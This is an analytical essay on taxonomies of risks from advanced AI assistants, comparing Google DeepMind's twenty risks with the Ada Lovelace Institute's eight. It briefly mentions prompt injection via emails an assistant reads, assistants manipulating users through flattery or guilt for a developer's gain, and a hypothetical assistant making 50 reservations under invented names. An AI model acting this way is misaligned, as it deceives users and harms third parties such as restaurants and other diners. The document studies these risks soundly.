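# Taxonomies of Risks from Advanced AI Assistants to Users and Society

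## What an advanced AI assistant is and what a risk taxonomy does

An advanced AI assistant is a program built on a large general-purpose AI model that converses in ordinary language, adapts to the person using it, and advises that person or carries out tasks for them. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are examples. Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa came earlier and ran on narrow AI, which mostly matched a request to one of a fixed set of commands. The newer programs use foundation models, which developers train on very broad data, including much of the text on the internet, and then adapt to many uses. The same assistant can therefore draft a letter, talk through a divorce and book a restaurant. An assistant is acting as an AI agent when it works through a series of steps towards a goal with little instruction along the way.

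ChatGPT alone has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to OpenAI figures that Bloomberg reported and DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* relayed on 3 December 2026. OpenAI's figure in February was 900 million. Estimates for the United States differ. The Pew Research Center found that 49% of adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years before, as TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reported in June. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), an Elon University survey, found that 65% had used a large language model in the past week. Question wording and sampling presumably account for much of the gap, so the growth in use is more certain than either percentage.

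Most of this use is conversation. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) summarises a Census Bureau survey from June 2025 in which 35.1% of American adults said that someone in their household had used AI to find information, 22.9% to come up with ideas and 20.9% to help with work. Only 4.5% said the household had used AI instead of hiring a person. But people do ask it questions they might once have saved for a professional. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) describes users working out their own diagnoses and making sense of lab results. Fewer people let AI act for them. In EY's *AI Sentiment Index Study Wave 2*, 13% of Canadian respondents said they had used AI that acted for them without human intervention, though this is a consultancy's survey and should be treated with some caution.

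### Two definitions

Whether an assistant is mainly something that acts or mainly something that talks is also where the two leading definitions part ways.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024), a book-length paper from Google DeepMind, defines an assistant as an artificial agent with a natural-language interface whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in one or more fields, in line with the user's expectations. In the paper's example, a user asks the assistant to book a restaurant table for that evening. The assistant asks about cuisine, location and time, and checks the user's calendar for conflicts. It then searches the web, offers options, and fills in and submits the form on the restaurant's website. The user delegates the task by setting the goal and leaving the assistant some discretion over the steps. The user's expectations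 limit that discretion, so the assistant should check with the user before doing something they would find surprising, even if the instruction could be read to allow it.

Gabriel and colleagues define assistants by their function. They considered defining assistants by what they can do, but rejected the idea because a system that failed at its task would then no longer count as one. Under the functional definition, a program that makes a serious mistake when sending an email for its user is an assistant that malfunctioned, and anyone studying harm needs to be able to describe it that way. The definition also leaves out moral criteria, so that people who disagree about what a good assistant would be can still agree on which programs they are arguing about.

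The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, published a different definition in December 2025. Wiggin's *Advanced AI Assistants*, a law firm's note on the institute's report, quotes it in full. It covers apps or integrations that run on foundation models, can hold a fluid conversation, can adapt closely to the individual user, and are designed to take on "particular human-like roles". *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025), an article by one of the institute's researchers, lists these roles as therapist, lawyer, personal assistant and companion. The definition makes the role central and does not require the program to do anything except talk. Sixteen months earlier, the institute's *AI assistants* (Smakman, 2024) had conceded that the term was hard to pin down and described a human-like interface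 that could "potentially take actions" for its user.

The choice of definition affects whether harms from companion chatbots count as harms from assistants. In one of the institute's scenarios, a user talks to an AI companion about many subjects, including politics. Over time the companion reflects one ideological stance back to the user and reinforces it, and the user's views become more intolerant. The companion does not buy, book or send anything. Under the institute's definition it is clearly an assistant, so the shift in the user's opinions belongs on any list of harms that assistants cause. Under the DeepMind definition, read literally, the same shift would count as a harm from some other kind of software, because the companion's function is to converse rather than carry out plans. Regulators already deal with such products. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned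 the companion app Replika, citing risks to minors and vulnerable people as well as breaches of data protection law.

The DeepMind paper covers more than its definition suggests. Gabriel and colleagues count information-seeking steps as actions, so a companion that looks things up for its user might qualify, and they discuss companions at length in chapters on human-like design and on appropriate relationships. The definition causes problems when people use it without those chapters. The DRCF, a forum of four British regulators, defines the related term "agentic AI" similarly, as systems that act for users, whereas ordinary generative AI only responds to queries. A regulator tracking harms from agentic AI in that sense would have no reason to record harms from companions.

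The Ada Lovelace Institute's definition has the opposite gap. A small firm might instruct an agent by text to match invoices to payments overnight. The agent has no persona and knows nothing about the person who set it up. If it pays the wrong supplier, that clearly counts as an assistant's error under DeepMind's definition, but at best doubtfully under the institute's. For listing harms, it seems better to include both programs that advise and programs that act, because including a marginal case has little downside, while the narrower reading would leave out much of what people currently do with these systems.

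### Harm, risk and taxonomy

A harm is damage that has occurred, while a risk is damage that may occur, and the size of a risk depends on its likelihood and severity. If an assistant misstates a rule about housing benefit and a tenant loses a month's income by relying on the answer, the tenant has suffered a harm. Everyone else who asks that assistant similar questions is at risk.

A risk taxonomy is an ordered set of defined categories into which people sort possible or actual harms. The definitions make it more than a list because they are supposed to lead two people to put the same case in the same category. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) uses six broad areas, including misinformation, malicious use and harms to human autonomy. It covers both established risks, which people had already observed, and emerging risks, which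 the researchers expected from where the technology was heading. Most taxonomies of risks from assistants also mix the two, and a reader who forgets this will mistake predicted harms for observed ones.

*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) describes several points at which organisations use taxonomies. Before launch, a red team (people who deliberately attack a system to find its failures) needs to know what kinds of failure to look for. In an impact assessment, an organisation works out whom a system might harm and how. After something has gone wrong, the people who keep incident records need categories to file it under, or they cannot tell whether it resembles earlier cases. A risk with no category tends to go untracked at each of these points.

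A taxonomy can also show which risks haven't been tested. Weidinger and colleagues sorted the safety tests for generative AI that they knew of in October 2023 by harm area. They counted 83 tests for representation harms, such as stereotyped or missing portrayals of particular groups, but found especially little coverage of harms to autonomy and of social and economic harms. Most of the worries about assistants fall in those less-tested areas.

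Lawmakers and their advisers can also use risk categories, because a court can only compensate kinds of damage that the law recognises. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Dilemmas and Regulation of Delegation* summarises eight risks the institute identified, ranging from distorted markets to widespread deskilling. The institute then wrote four concrete scenarios with the law firm AWO, including the political companion, and looked for any way the injured person could get redress.

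### Three levels at which a risk can arise

The six harm areas in the 2023 paper have influenced later work less than the paper's other half, which separates three levels at which to look for risks. The first is capability, which covers the system's training data, components and outputs. The second is human interaction, which covers what happens when particular people use the system for particular ends. The third is systemic impact, which covers the effects of widespread use on institutions, the economy and the natural environment.

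Weidinger and colleagues illustrate the levels with misinformation. At the capability level, testers can measure how often a system produces false statements. Whether those statements mislead anyone depends on who reads them, in what setting, and whether the application labels them as machine-made, so researchers have to study users. Whether public trust in shared sources of information declines also depends on other factors, such as the presence of fact-checking institutions, so experiments on individual users can't settle that question.

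The idea comes from safety engineering. Engineers in industries that handled hazardous materials used to examine each component for ways it could fail, then judge the whole plant by the combined results. That worked tolerably for contained processes, but it works badly where people and software interact freely, because the combination can hurt someone even when every component performs as specified. Testing at all three levels can go on at once. The boundaries between the levels are gradual. For example, a system that performs worse for some groups of users may give early warning of unequal effects across society.

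The second and third levels matter more for assistants than for most software. One example is deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. A capability test might correctly find that an assistant reads medical images very accurately. But that accuracy gives doctors a reason to rely on it, and a doctor who does so for a year may read images less well without it. A high score at the first level is therefore a reason to look at the second. If most doctors in a specialty lose the skill, hospitals lose the people who could notice when the assistant is wrong, which is a systemic effect. In 2023, the great majority of the tests that Weidinger and colleagues found measured capability.

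How an organisation deploys an assistant affects where problems are likely to appear. The assistant can automate a task, doing it without the worker, or augment it, helping a worker who still does the task. One of the job tasks that La Malfa and colleagues examined is an acute care nurse's duty to diagnose conditions that could rapidly become dangerous. An agent that made the diagnosis and passed it on by itself would automate the task, and its mistakes would reach the patient unchecked. An agent that suggested a diagnosis for the nurse to accept or reject would augment the task. This is safer only to the extent that the nurse keeps checking the suggestions for errors. Overreliance means accepting an assistant's output more often than its accuracy warrants. If the nurse approves every suggestion, the task is effectively automated, even though a person still signs off on the diagnosis.

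### Four ways of building a taxonomy

Taxonomies also differ in where their categories come from, which affects how far a reader should trust them and on what.

Gabriel and colleagues relied on expert foresight. Groups of ethicists, engineers, designers and social scientists reasoned from the state of the technology in early 2024 to the problems it might cause, and outside experts commented on the drafts. Gabriel and colleagues justify this method by arguing that few studies of capable assistants existed, and that by the time the effects were certain it would probably be too late to change course. They acknowledge that foresight will miss some risks, and that a paper written by specialists alone is likely to have blind spots that wider public participation might have exposed.

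A second method is literature review, in which researchers collect and merge published categories. Weidinger and colleagues built their six areas this way. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2026) presents the DeepMind paper as the twenty-fourth framework in a catalogue. Reviews are broad, but they share the limits of the work they cover. Also, if several later frameworks repeat one team's conjecture, a reviewer who counts mentions may mistake the repetition for independent support.

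Researchers can derive risk categories from the reported failures logged in databases such as the AI Incident Database. This approach is the best grounded of the four, but it covers only harms that somebody noticed, reported and made public. A judge will read a lawyer's brief that cites invented cases, but a radiologist's declining skill at reading scans leaves no comparable document.

The newest method is to generate scenarios with a language model. La Malfa and colleagues gave a model a structured description of how workplace agents can go wrong, together with 2,078 job tasks from a US government database, and obtained 8,356 short accounts of possible harm. This method covers occupations for which nobody has reported an incident. But the number of scenarios in a category measures how readily the model writes about that kind of harm, which may have little to do with how often it occurs.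 The model was also trained on published text, so its scenarios probably miss some of the same harms that the literature does.

In practice, people combine methods. La Malfa and colleagues added 222 recorded incidents to their generated scenarios. *How can (A)I help?* describes the Ada Lovelace Institute's plan to combine literature review, legal analysis, expert interviews and research with the public. Combining methods improves coverage but cannot resolve every disagreement between them. When experts and generated scenarios both include a risk that hardly appears in incident records, the harm may be occurring without leaving a public trace, or it may be uncommon. Distinguishing these possibilities requires direct measurement of the assistants' users.

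## Google DeepMind's 2024 classification

When Gabriel and colleagues published *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* in April 2024, most of what they described did not exist as a product. Companies were building tools that could book flights and manage calendars but had generally not released them, according to Axios' *Google finds AI agents pose fresh ethical challenges* (2024). The classification is therefore a set of forecasts, some of which can now be checked.

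Fifty-seven people wrote the paper, in teams that each took a subject such as trust, privacy or cooperation. They call their form of expert foresight "sociotechnical speculative ethics". They sometimes had little evidence to reason from. Most studies of trust in AI, for instance, took place in controlled settings, and the authors note that researchers still had to confirm the results in ordinary use.

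*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* acknowledges that foresight leaves blind spots and describes many of its empirical claims as conjectures for later experiments to test. It says less about another limit, which is that its final chapter lists twenty risks without ranking them by likelihood or severity and says only that they "may" or "could" happen. The list works as a checklist, but a regulator with a small budget would need other evidence to decide where to start.

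### The balance between user, developer and society

AI researchers use the word alignment for the problem of getting a system to act on the right goals or values. Much of their work has concerned one person and one system, and asked whether the system does what the person intends. Gabriel and colleagues argue that this is too narrow for assistants, which act on other people as well. They consider four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned, on their account, if it disproportionately favours one of these at the expense of another. It might favour:

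- itself over the user or over society;
- the user over society;
- the developer over the user or over society;
- society over the user, for example by restricting people too much in the name of national security.

They add two cases in which the assistant harms the user or society and nobody gains, as when it simply breaks.

For *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Gabriel and his co-author Shannon Vallor, an Edinburgh philosopher. Vallor gave an example of an assistant serving its user too well. Someone asks it to book a quiet restaurant for an anniversary dinner. The assistant reserves a table, then makes 50 more reservations under invented names so that the room will be empty. The user gets the quiet dinner they asked for, but the restaurant loses an evening's income and other diners can't get a table. Automated software already does something similar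 with concert tickets, buying large numbers to resell at a profit.

Not every imbalance counts as misalignment. Strong privacy protections might favour the user over a developer who wants the data, but *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* classes this as a commercial problem for the developer and not necessarily an ethical one.

The difficult word in the definition is "disproportionately". Gabriel and colleagues say the standard should come from laws, rights and principles that people reach through fair public deliberation. Until a society has held that deliberation, developers can use the framework to identify whose interests to consider, but not how much weight to give each. This matters little for the fake reservations, which are plainly wrong. But suppose an assistant checks a hospital's booking page every second and takes the first cancelled appointment for its user. The assistant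 breaks no rule, but patients without one wait longer. Developers can use the framework to recognize this conflict but not to settle it.

Its treatment of skill loss is also open to question. The authors give "cognitive deskilling" as an example of a harm that benefits nobody. Yet a user who can no longer manage without an assistant is a more dependable customer, and the same chapter warns that developers may profit from locking users in. Developers may therefore need outside pressure to address deskilling, whereas they would have their own reasons to fix a fault that benefited nobody.

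### The twenty risks

The final chapter sorts the risks into three groups, which follow the main parts of the paper. The names here are shortened.

| Group | Risk | How it might arise |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, safety and misuse | Conflict with the user's interests | The assistant pursues a poor measure of the user's well-being |
| | Conflict with society's interests | Users or developers gain while others bear the cost |
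| | Imposed values | Developers' values spread to people who do not share them |
| | Malicious use | Criminals use assistants for phishing, harmful code or false content |
| | Adversarial attacks | Attackers get past safeguards, or hide instructions in an email the assistant reads |
| Human–assistant interaction | Manipulation | The assistant gets round the user's judgement to benefit a developer or third party |
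| | Hindered self-actualisation | The user loses skills, curiosity or control over the direction of their life |
| | Frictionless relationships | Users come to prefer an assistant that never disagrees |
| | Undue anthropomorphism | Users believe the assistant has feelings |
| | Emotional dependence | Users find it very hard to part with the assistant |
| | Material dependence | Users need a service that the developer has not committed to maintain |
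| | Undue trust | Users overestimate the assistant's ability or loyalty |
| | Loss of privacy | The assistant reveals sensitive data, or someone reuses it without permission |
| Society | Coordination problems | Each assistant serves its own user and everyone ends up worse off |
| | Weaker social ties | People choose assistants over other people |
| | Misinformation | The assistant tailors information to what the user already believes |
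| | Disinformation campaigns | Propagandists use assistants to sway opinion covertly |
| | Job loss | Assistants take over tasks and employers need fewer workers |
| | Deeper inequality | Wealthier people and better-connected regions get most of the benefit |
| | Environmental harm | Training and running the models uses energy |

### Risks that come from handing things over

Several of the twenty categories cover risks that arise because a user has delegated something to the assistant. One of these, hindered self-actualisation, includes loss of skill but is much broader. An assistant that learns what its user likes also influences what the user later likes, and it can be hard to tell whether the system is learning a preference or creating one. A user who often takes the assistant's advice may start following it by default, even on decisions the assistant is badly suited to. Quick answers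 also give the user less need to develop skills or think critically.

That last point describes upskilling inhibition, the failure to acquire a skill because the AI does the practice. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* mentions the loss of existing skills in a footnote to its chapter on trust, where the concern is that users will be stranded if a developer withdraws a feature they rely on. Separating the two would have been better because they call for different evidence. For example, a study of students who never learned to write an essay unaided is weak evidence about whether experienced doctors get worse. The paper had little direct evidence on either, though a Polish study of colonoscopy and several controlled trials have since provided some.

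The chapter on trust distinguishes competence trust, the belief that an assistant can do a task, from alignment trust, the belief that the assistant or its developer is on the user's side. Misplaced competence trust leads to overreliance and is most dangerous when users lack the knowledge to check the work, such as when someone with no financial training lets an assistant manage their savings.

Misplaced alignment trust can do harm even when the assistant is very capable. In one of the paper's examples, a user believes that an assistant is choosing holidays to suit their tastes, but the developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that paid for access. The bookings may all go through without error, so a test of accuracy would not reveal the problem. The user also has no easy way to find out how the assistant ranked the options.

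The same holiday could also go under manipulation, which covers hidden influence that benefits the developer or a third party. The paper's example is a fitness assistant that claims to promote the user's health but also aims to keep the user engaged. The paper lists ways an assistant might exert such influence, including flattery, guilt, an air of authority and knowledge of a person's particular weaknesses. Someone filing the holiday case could reasonably choose either category, or conflict with the user's interests. This overlap matters little for a checklist, but it is more of a problem for counting incidents, because two people could file the same event differently and get different totals.

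Gabriel and colleagues describe emotional dependence as the far end of a range that begins with something as harmless as a child's attachment to a toy. A dependent user finds it very hard or impossible to give the assistant up, and someone could exploit the attachment to change what the user believes or does. A person who exploits a dependent friend risks the friend's anger or the loss of the friendship, but an assistant has no feelings for such a reaction to hurt.

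Material dependence arises when a user would face practical difficulties if they stopped using an assistant. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a visually impaired person who decides not to register for a public assistance programme because their AI assistant already helps them get around the city. If the developer then discontinues the product, the user has neither the assistant nor the programme's support. The paper also cites a real case, the companion app Replika, whose developer, Luka, removed some features in early 2023. One user objected that the companions met specific emotional needs and were not interchangeable goods. This objection suggests that material and emotional dependence are hard to separate in practice. Records of real conversations are a better guide to how common they are than either example.

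Gabriel and colleagues conclude that developers whose users depend on them take on moral duties similar to those of doctors and therapists, though they do not argue that the professional duty of care applies directly to AI developers. At a minimum, they say, a developer should plan for what happens to users when a service ends.

### When assistants deal with one another

Coordination failures can occur even if every assistant serves its user faithfully. In the paper's example, two friends, Rita and Robert, each ask an assistant to find a restaurant for their dinner together. Rita prefers Japanese food and Robert prefers Italian, and the town has one sushi restaurant and one pizzeria.

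Suppose eating together at one's favourite restaurant is worth 2 points, eating together at the other is worth 1, and eating apart is worth nothing. If Rita's assistant makes a sushi booking that it cannot reverse, Robert must choose between 1 point and none, so he joins her. Rita gets 2 points because her assistant committed first. But Robert's assistant has the same incentive to commit first, and if both commit at the same moment, the friends eat apart and get nothing.

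This hardly matters for a dinner. The paper is more concerned with elected officials who use assistants to negotiate a public budget, where the faster assistant could in effect coerce the other side. Developers would also have reason to compete on how fast their assistants commit, since the fastest would do best for their own users.

Gabriel and colleagues describe thousands of assistants crashing a system by trying to book the same service at once. They also warn of runaway processes, in which automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene. On 6 May 2010, US shares lost a trillion dollars in market value in fifteen minutes and regained most of it within another twenty. Many experts blame automated trading, and the selling stopped only when an automatic safeguard paused the market. Vallor told Hendrix that developers can perhaps learn by trial and error where little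 is at stake, but not with hospitals or the power grid.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* mentions "market distortion" in passing as one result of assistants that serve only their own users, but doesn't give it a category. If an assistant steered a buyer towards a hotel that had paid for the recommendation, the paper's list would count this as a harm to the buyer, and the effect on competing hotels would have to go under conflict with society's interests.

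### Expert advice as an opportunity

The final chapter lists opportunities alongside the risks. One is that assistants could "democratise access to expert-level judgement" on subjects including health care and job applications, because people can use them without specialist knowledge. This would especially benefit people who cannot afford a professional.

However, none of the twenty risks concerns professional standards. The paper mostly treats professions as models for AI developers to learn from. Doctors, for example, work within a long tradition of norms about what a good doctor does, and therapists combine friendliness with some emotional distance. It does not examine in any sustained way whether assistants might weaken these standards.

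A tenant might ask an assistant whether a landlord can evict them. A correct answer would illustrate the opportunity, while a wrong answer that the tenant relies on would belong under undue trust. Neither heading covers the fact that a solicitor would have needed a licence and could have been liable for careless advice. Professions fall between the individual user and society as a whole, and the paper's three groups barely cover that level.

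### The evaluation gap and the recommendations

Gabriel and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the mismatch between what developers usually test and where these harms occur. Most tests examine the model's outputs, but dependence, undue trust and coordination failures appear only when people use assistants, sometimes many people over a long period. Gabriel and colleagues found that adequate tests for manipulation and inappropriate relationships were limited or missing.

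They give practical reasons for this. Studies of users take time and money, and need participants and an ethics review, which some AI developers are not used to arranging. The outcomes are also hard to measure. Asking people how happy they feel after a conversation, for example, would miss a dependence that takes months to develop. Following users for longer would help, but collecting enough data on their well-being could invade their privacy. Tests also usually cover a product's intended use, so nobody may think to check whether people are becoming attached to an assistant designed for office work.

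The paper suggests that companies extend the work of their existing user-testing teams to these ethical questions. It gives model developers the main responsibility for testing capabilities and product developers the main responsibility for studying users. It argues that public bodies are better placed to assess effects on the economy and the environment.

The final chapter makes 24 recommendations, including long-term studies of users, reminders to take a break, caution about letting assistants talk as if they were people, and shared systems for reporting incidents. Many are calls for more research or requests that developers "consider" a measure. The chapter on cooperation goes further and suggests that regulators may need the power to make a developer withdraw an assistant already in use, much as aviation manufacturers must recall faulty products. The final list omits this proposal, which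 is a weakness because voluntary measures are least likely to work for the risks from which developers profit.

### Criticism and the authors' replies

In *Are we ready to navigate the complex ethics of advanced AI assistants?*, Maynard, an outside reader, called the paper one of the most comprehensive and thoughtful of its kind he had read in a while.

An obvious objection to the analysis is that a company building assistants wrote about their dangers. Of the 57 authors, 52 list an affiliation with Google DeepMind, Google Research or Jigsaw, another Google unit. Scientific American later cited Gabriel's remark that agents would free people from mundane tasks as an example of "big tech's sales pitch". Hendrix asked the authors whether companies whose duties are largely to shareholders could deploy such technology responsibly.

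Gabriel replied that developers learn early what a technology may look like, and so have a responsibility to think through its consequences. He also argued that an assistant that merely flattered its users could not succeed in the long term. The paper, however, says that economic incentives make it quite possible for developers to put users' short-term preferences ahead of their well-being. Vallor, who pointed out that she does not work for Google, said more bluntly that incentives in the commercial AI sector are misaligned with the outcomes people want, and that developers need to accept duties of care, perhaps under pressure from regulation or public resistance.

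The paper lists developers' gains at the expense of users and of society as forms of misalignment, and it describes how a company might exploit its customers' attachment. If the interests of the authors' employer influenced the classification, the sign is more likely to be an omission, since none of the twenty risks is about a few companies controlling the assistants that everyone else relies on.

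Hendrix also asked Vallor whether the choices the authors describe are still open, given how much the industry has already decided. Vallor acknowledged those decisions but agreed with Gabriel, who had said earlier in the interview that nothing they had discussed was predetermined. She added that "we" do not make these decisions, because a few governments and multinational companies hold most of the power, but that people have successfully resisted such imbalances before. She wanted the public to share in making the decisions, not just in discussing them.

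This is a better answer to the charge of fatalism than to the narrower complaint that *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* mostly discusses what kind of assistants to build and seldom whether to build them. The paper does say that developers without the right expertise should stay out of sensitive areas such as mental health, and that test results might justify stopping work until a problem is solved. But it includes little discussion of whether society should do without human-like companions altogether.

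### What later events bore out

The forecast of rapid, large-scale adoption has held up well, as the growth in ChatGPT's use shows. The shift from assistants that converse to assistants that act has been slower among the general public, but it is under way. Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues observed in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (2025) that developers were turning to agents that could operate with little human intervention. An opinion piece in Undark (2026) described agents that make phone calls, file work orders and create cryptocurrency wallets. Its main example was OpenClaw, software that gives agents lasting memory and broad permissions, often for users who do not understand the security implications.

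Assistants have also begun to interact with each other, as the paper expected. Moltbook, which Undark also discusses, is a chatroom for AI agents only. It shows that the setting for the paper's coordination problems exists, but not that the problems have occurred. Users who grant permissions they do not understand are showing the kind of misplaced trust the paper predicted, but this alone doesn't show how many have been harmed.

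Events have also drawn attention to the question of who is responsible for an agent's mistakes, which has no category of its own among the twenty risks. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* discusses developers' accountability in several places, mostly as a way of earning users' trust. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, by James Evans and three of the earlier paper's lead authors, treats responsibility as a pressing issue in its own right because people need to know who is responsible for agents operating in the world and what happens when they go wrong.

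## The Ada Lovelace Institute's eight risks

The eight risks that the Ada Lovelace Institute set out in late 2025 cover two subjects for which Gabriel and colleagues had no category: who is accountable for professional advice, and how much power a few companies gain when everyone relies on their assistants. The difference is probably because Gabriel and colleagues wrote largely for developers, while the institute wrote mainly for policymakers. The institute launched in 2018 to make data and AI work for people and society, according to its *Strategy 2025-28* (2025).

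Smakman's August 2024 article announced the project. Its main publications were *Delegation Nation*, on why assistants matter, and *The Regulation of Delegation*, a legal analysis of the four scenarios. The analysis found that English law gave "no meaningful protection" against the harms, according to MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025).

Under the institute's plan, experts can suggest how a harm might happen, and lawyers can work out whether a person who suffered it would have any remedy. But none of the plan's methods measures how often the harm occurs, so the eight risks are mostly reasoned forecasts, like DeepMind's twenty.

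The institute defines assistants by their human-like roles, so it is natural to sort their dangers by role too. An assistant acting as a therapist can fail to detect that its user is getting worse, and one acting as a lawyer can cause someone to lose a benefit claim. A personal assistant can spend money badly, and a companion can change its user's political views. Smakman concludes that the danger depends on who uses the assistant and in what setting. Sorting by role works for harms to users but less well for monopoly power, which could grow out of any of these roles.

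### What the eight risks are

The first risk the institute lists is that assistants may fail to deliver the "sustained, broadly felt economic benefits" that companies use to market them. Developers promise higher productivity, lower costs and easier access to professional services. The worry is presumably that employers and public bodies will reorganise around these promises, and the gains will be small, brief or confined to a few firms. The institute doesn't explicitly list job losses, and its closest reference to them is the phrase "broadly felt".

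The institute also expects advanced assistants to pose far greater risks to privacy and security than earlier digital technologies did. Smakman explained in 2024 that the newer assistants remember more about a user, and for longer. People may also tell a conversational program more intimate things than a company could infer from their browsing, without knowing how long the company will keep that information.

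Market distortion is a change in what people buy, what they pay or whom they buy from that is caused by an assistant rather than by buyers' preferences or sellers' merits. The institute groups it with weaker consumers and stronger monopolies. Assistants distort markets through gatekeeping, which means managing which products, information and ideas their users see. Large companies can build assistants into the phones, computers and social networks that billions of people already use, while smaller firms often build theirs on a large company's model. An assistant that has spent a year learning someone's habits is also hard to leave, because a rival would have to learn them from scratch.

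Gatekeeping could also give assistants a powerful and hard-to-detect influence on political views. This influence would be harder for others to criticise than a newspaper's slant, because usually only the user sees the chat. In October 2025 the Dutch data protection authority warned voters against using chatbots to choose a candidate, calling their advice "unreliable and clearly biased".

The institute expects widespread deskilling, both cognitive and practical. Cognitive deskilling would include losing the ability to form opinions independently, an ability Smakman considers at risk. An example of practical deskilling would be a bookkeeper who can no longer reconcile accounts without help. The list has no separate item for upskilling inhibition.

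Another risk is damage to mental health and "flourishing". Assistants tend to be endlessly supportive, and a user may come to depend on one and withdraw from other people. The supportive manner can also hide an assistant's failure to detect a crisis. Including flourishing extends the category to people who are not ill but whose lives go worse than they might have, a harm that is much harder to measure.

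The remaining two risks concern expertise. Assistants may lower the quality of some public and professional services. In Smakman's early examples, a mental health helpline's chatbot gave harmful dieting advice to people with eating disorders, and a New York City chatbot gave local business owners advice that would have led them to break the law. Assistants may also call into question the standards, protections and liability rules that govern professionals. In law and mental health care, these norms developed over decades, partly to prevent disasters and to give injured clients redress. When an assistant gives the advice, it may be unclear which norms apply and to whom, even if the advice is right.

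### A trusted go-between, run for profit

Smakman accepts that manipulation and emotional dependence are old dangers, but says it is new for them to arise through a commercial relationship with a technology. The assistant learns what the user likes and believes. The user finds it helpful, begins to trust it, and gradually stops checking its suggestions. By then the company behind the assistant can profit from steering the user, who is unlikely to notice.

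A mortgage broker on commission is also a trusted go-between with something to sell. Smakman grants that people influence each other this way, but argues that the law has not dealt before with a company able to do it at scale.

It is uncertain how far people have stopped checking AI's answers. In September 2025, the British consumer organisation Which? surveyed 2,092 users of AI search, who reported relying on AI more than on traditional search only for drafting text and managing money. One respondent used it to find the cheapest price for things but would not ask its advice on any other subject. This is weaker reliance than the institute's argument assumes, although misplaced trust is expensive when managing money. People can also rely on a tool and still check it, and they may be poor judges of how much they check.

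The profit motive matters most for the risks involving markets and political influence, where somebody gains by steering the user. It matters less for deskilling, because users would lose their arithmetic skills just as fast with an assistant run by a charity. Bad advice doesn't require a profit motive either, since New York's chatbot gave it on behalf of a city government that presumably had nothing to gain. A ban on paid recommendations would therefore help with only some of the eight risks.

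### Harms, causes and overlaps

Some of the eight risks are harms to a person, and others are conditions that make harm more likely or harder to put right.

| Item | Kind | Main overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Missing economic benefits | A gain that does not arrive | Worse services, if organisations cut staff in expectation of it |
| Privacy and security | A harm, and a means to other harms | Markets and politics, where personal data helps to steer people |
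| Distorted markets | A harm to buyers and rival sellers; monopoly is also a cause | Privacy, because stored data makes leaving harder |
| Political influence | A harm if it is hidden or unwanted | Deskilling, where users stop forming their own opinions |
| Deskilling | A harm, and a cause of later errors | Worse services |
| Damage to mental health | A harm | Worse services, where an assistant replaces care |
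| Worse services | A harm to clients and patients | Professional standards |
| Uncertain standards and liability | A cause, and an obstacle to redress | Worse services |

The risk that economic benefits fail to appear fits least well on a list of harms. A company that buys an assistant and gains nothing has wasted its money, which is an ordinary commercial risk. The failure becomes a public problem if, say, a council has already dismissed its housing advisers because it expected an assistant to do their work. This risk is also independent of the others, since assistants could raise productivity enormously and still deskill the workforce.

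Poor services and uncertain liability overlap, so counting incidents would be as hard here as with DeepMind's categories. Suppose an advice centre's assistant misstates a deadline and a tenant loses a benefit claim. The wrong answer is a failure of service, and the tenant gets no compensation because no one is clearly liable. Both headings are useful to a legislator because the remedies differ. Better testing might have prevented the error, and a liability rule would have compensated the tenant.

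### Have the economic benefits arrived?

In 2024 Smakman found "scant evidence" for developers' claims about productivity and cost. Assistants have become far more capable since then, so the main doubt now is whether the gains reach firms and households, rather than whether assistants can do the work.

Companies have reported limited gains from AI so far. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, possibly a very small one, and that share was flat. Profits are also an imperfect test of the institute's claim, because a company can earn more without its workers or customers being better off.

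The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. These figures measure the effect of spending on AI, which would have raised GDP even if nobody found the assistants useful, so they aren't evidence that the assistants make people more productive. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

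There are two good reasons not to treat this as proof of failure. First, RAND, an American research organisation, points out that GDP largely overlooks the value of free services such as chatbots, and most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing. Second, the gains may be delayed. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, compared AI to the dynamo, which businesses had to reorganise around before its full productivity effects appeared. The measurement problem doesn't explain McKinsey's result as well, since a firm that saved a lot of money should see it in its own accounts. Delay could explain both results, but that is hard to test until more time has passed.

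Checking the output also uses up some of the time saved. *Botsitting* (Crick, 2026) describes a survey of 6,000 digital workers in the United States, Britain and Australia, who spent an average of 6.4 hours a week giving AI systems context, checking their output and correcting errors. That is about a sixth of a 40-hour week. The survey came from Glean, which sells AI to workplaces, so the exact figure deserves some caution. If it is roughly right, an assistant that saves ten hours of work leaves the worker fewer than four hours ahead. Employers could increase the net saving by telling staff to check less, but that would increase overreliance.

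Even large gains might not be widely shared. According to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), AI can raise output per worker by complementing workers, replacing them or freeing them for new activities. These routes distribute the benefits differently. The evidence to late 2026 supports the institute's doubts about the scale of the benefits so far. It is still unclear whether the benefits will last or be widely shared.

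### Privacy and security

This category covers both privacy and security, which are different problems. A company can harm privacy by putting data it legitimately holds to a new use, even if no outsider has breached its security.

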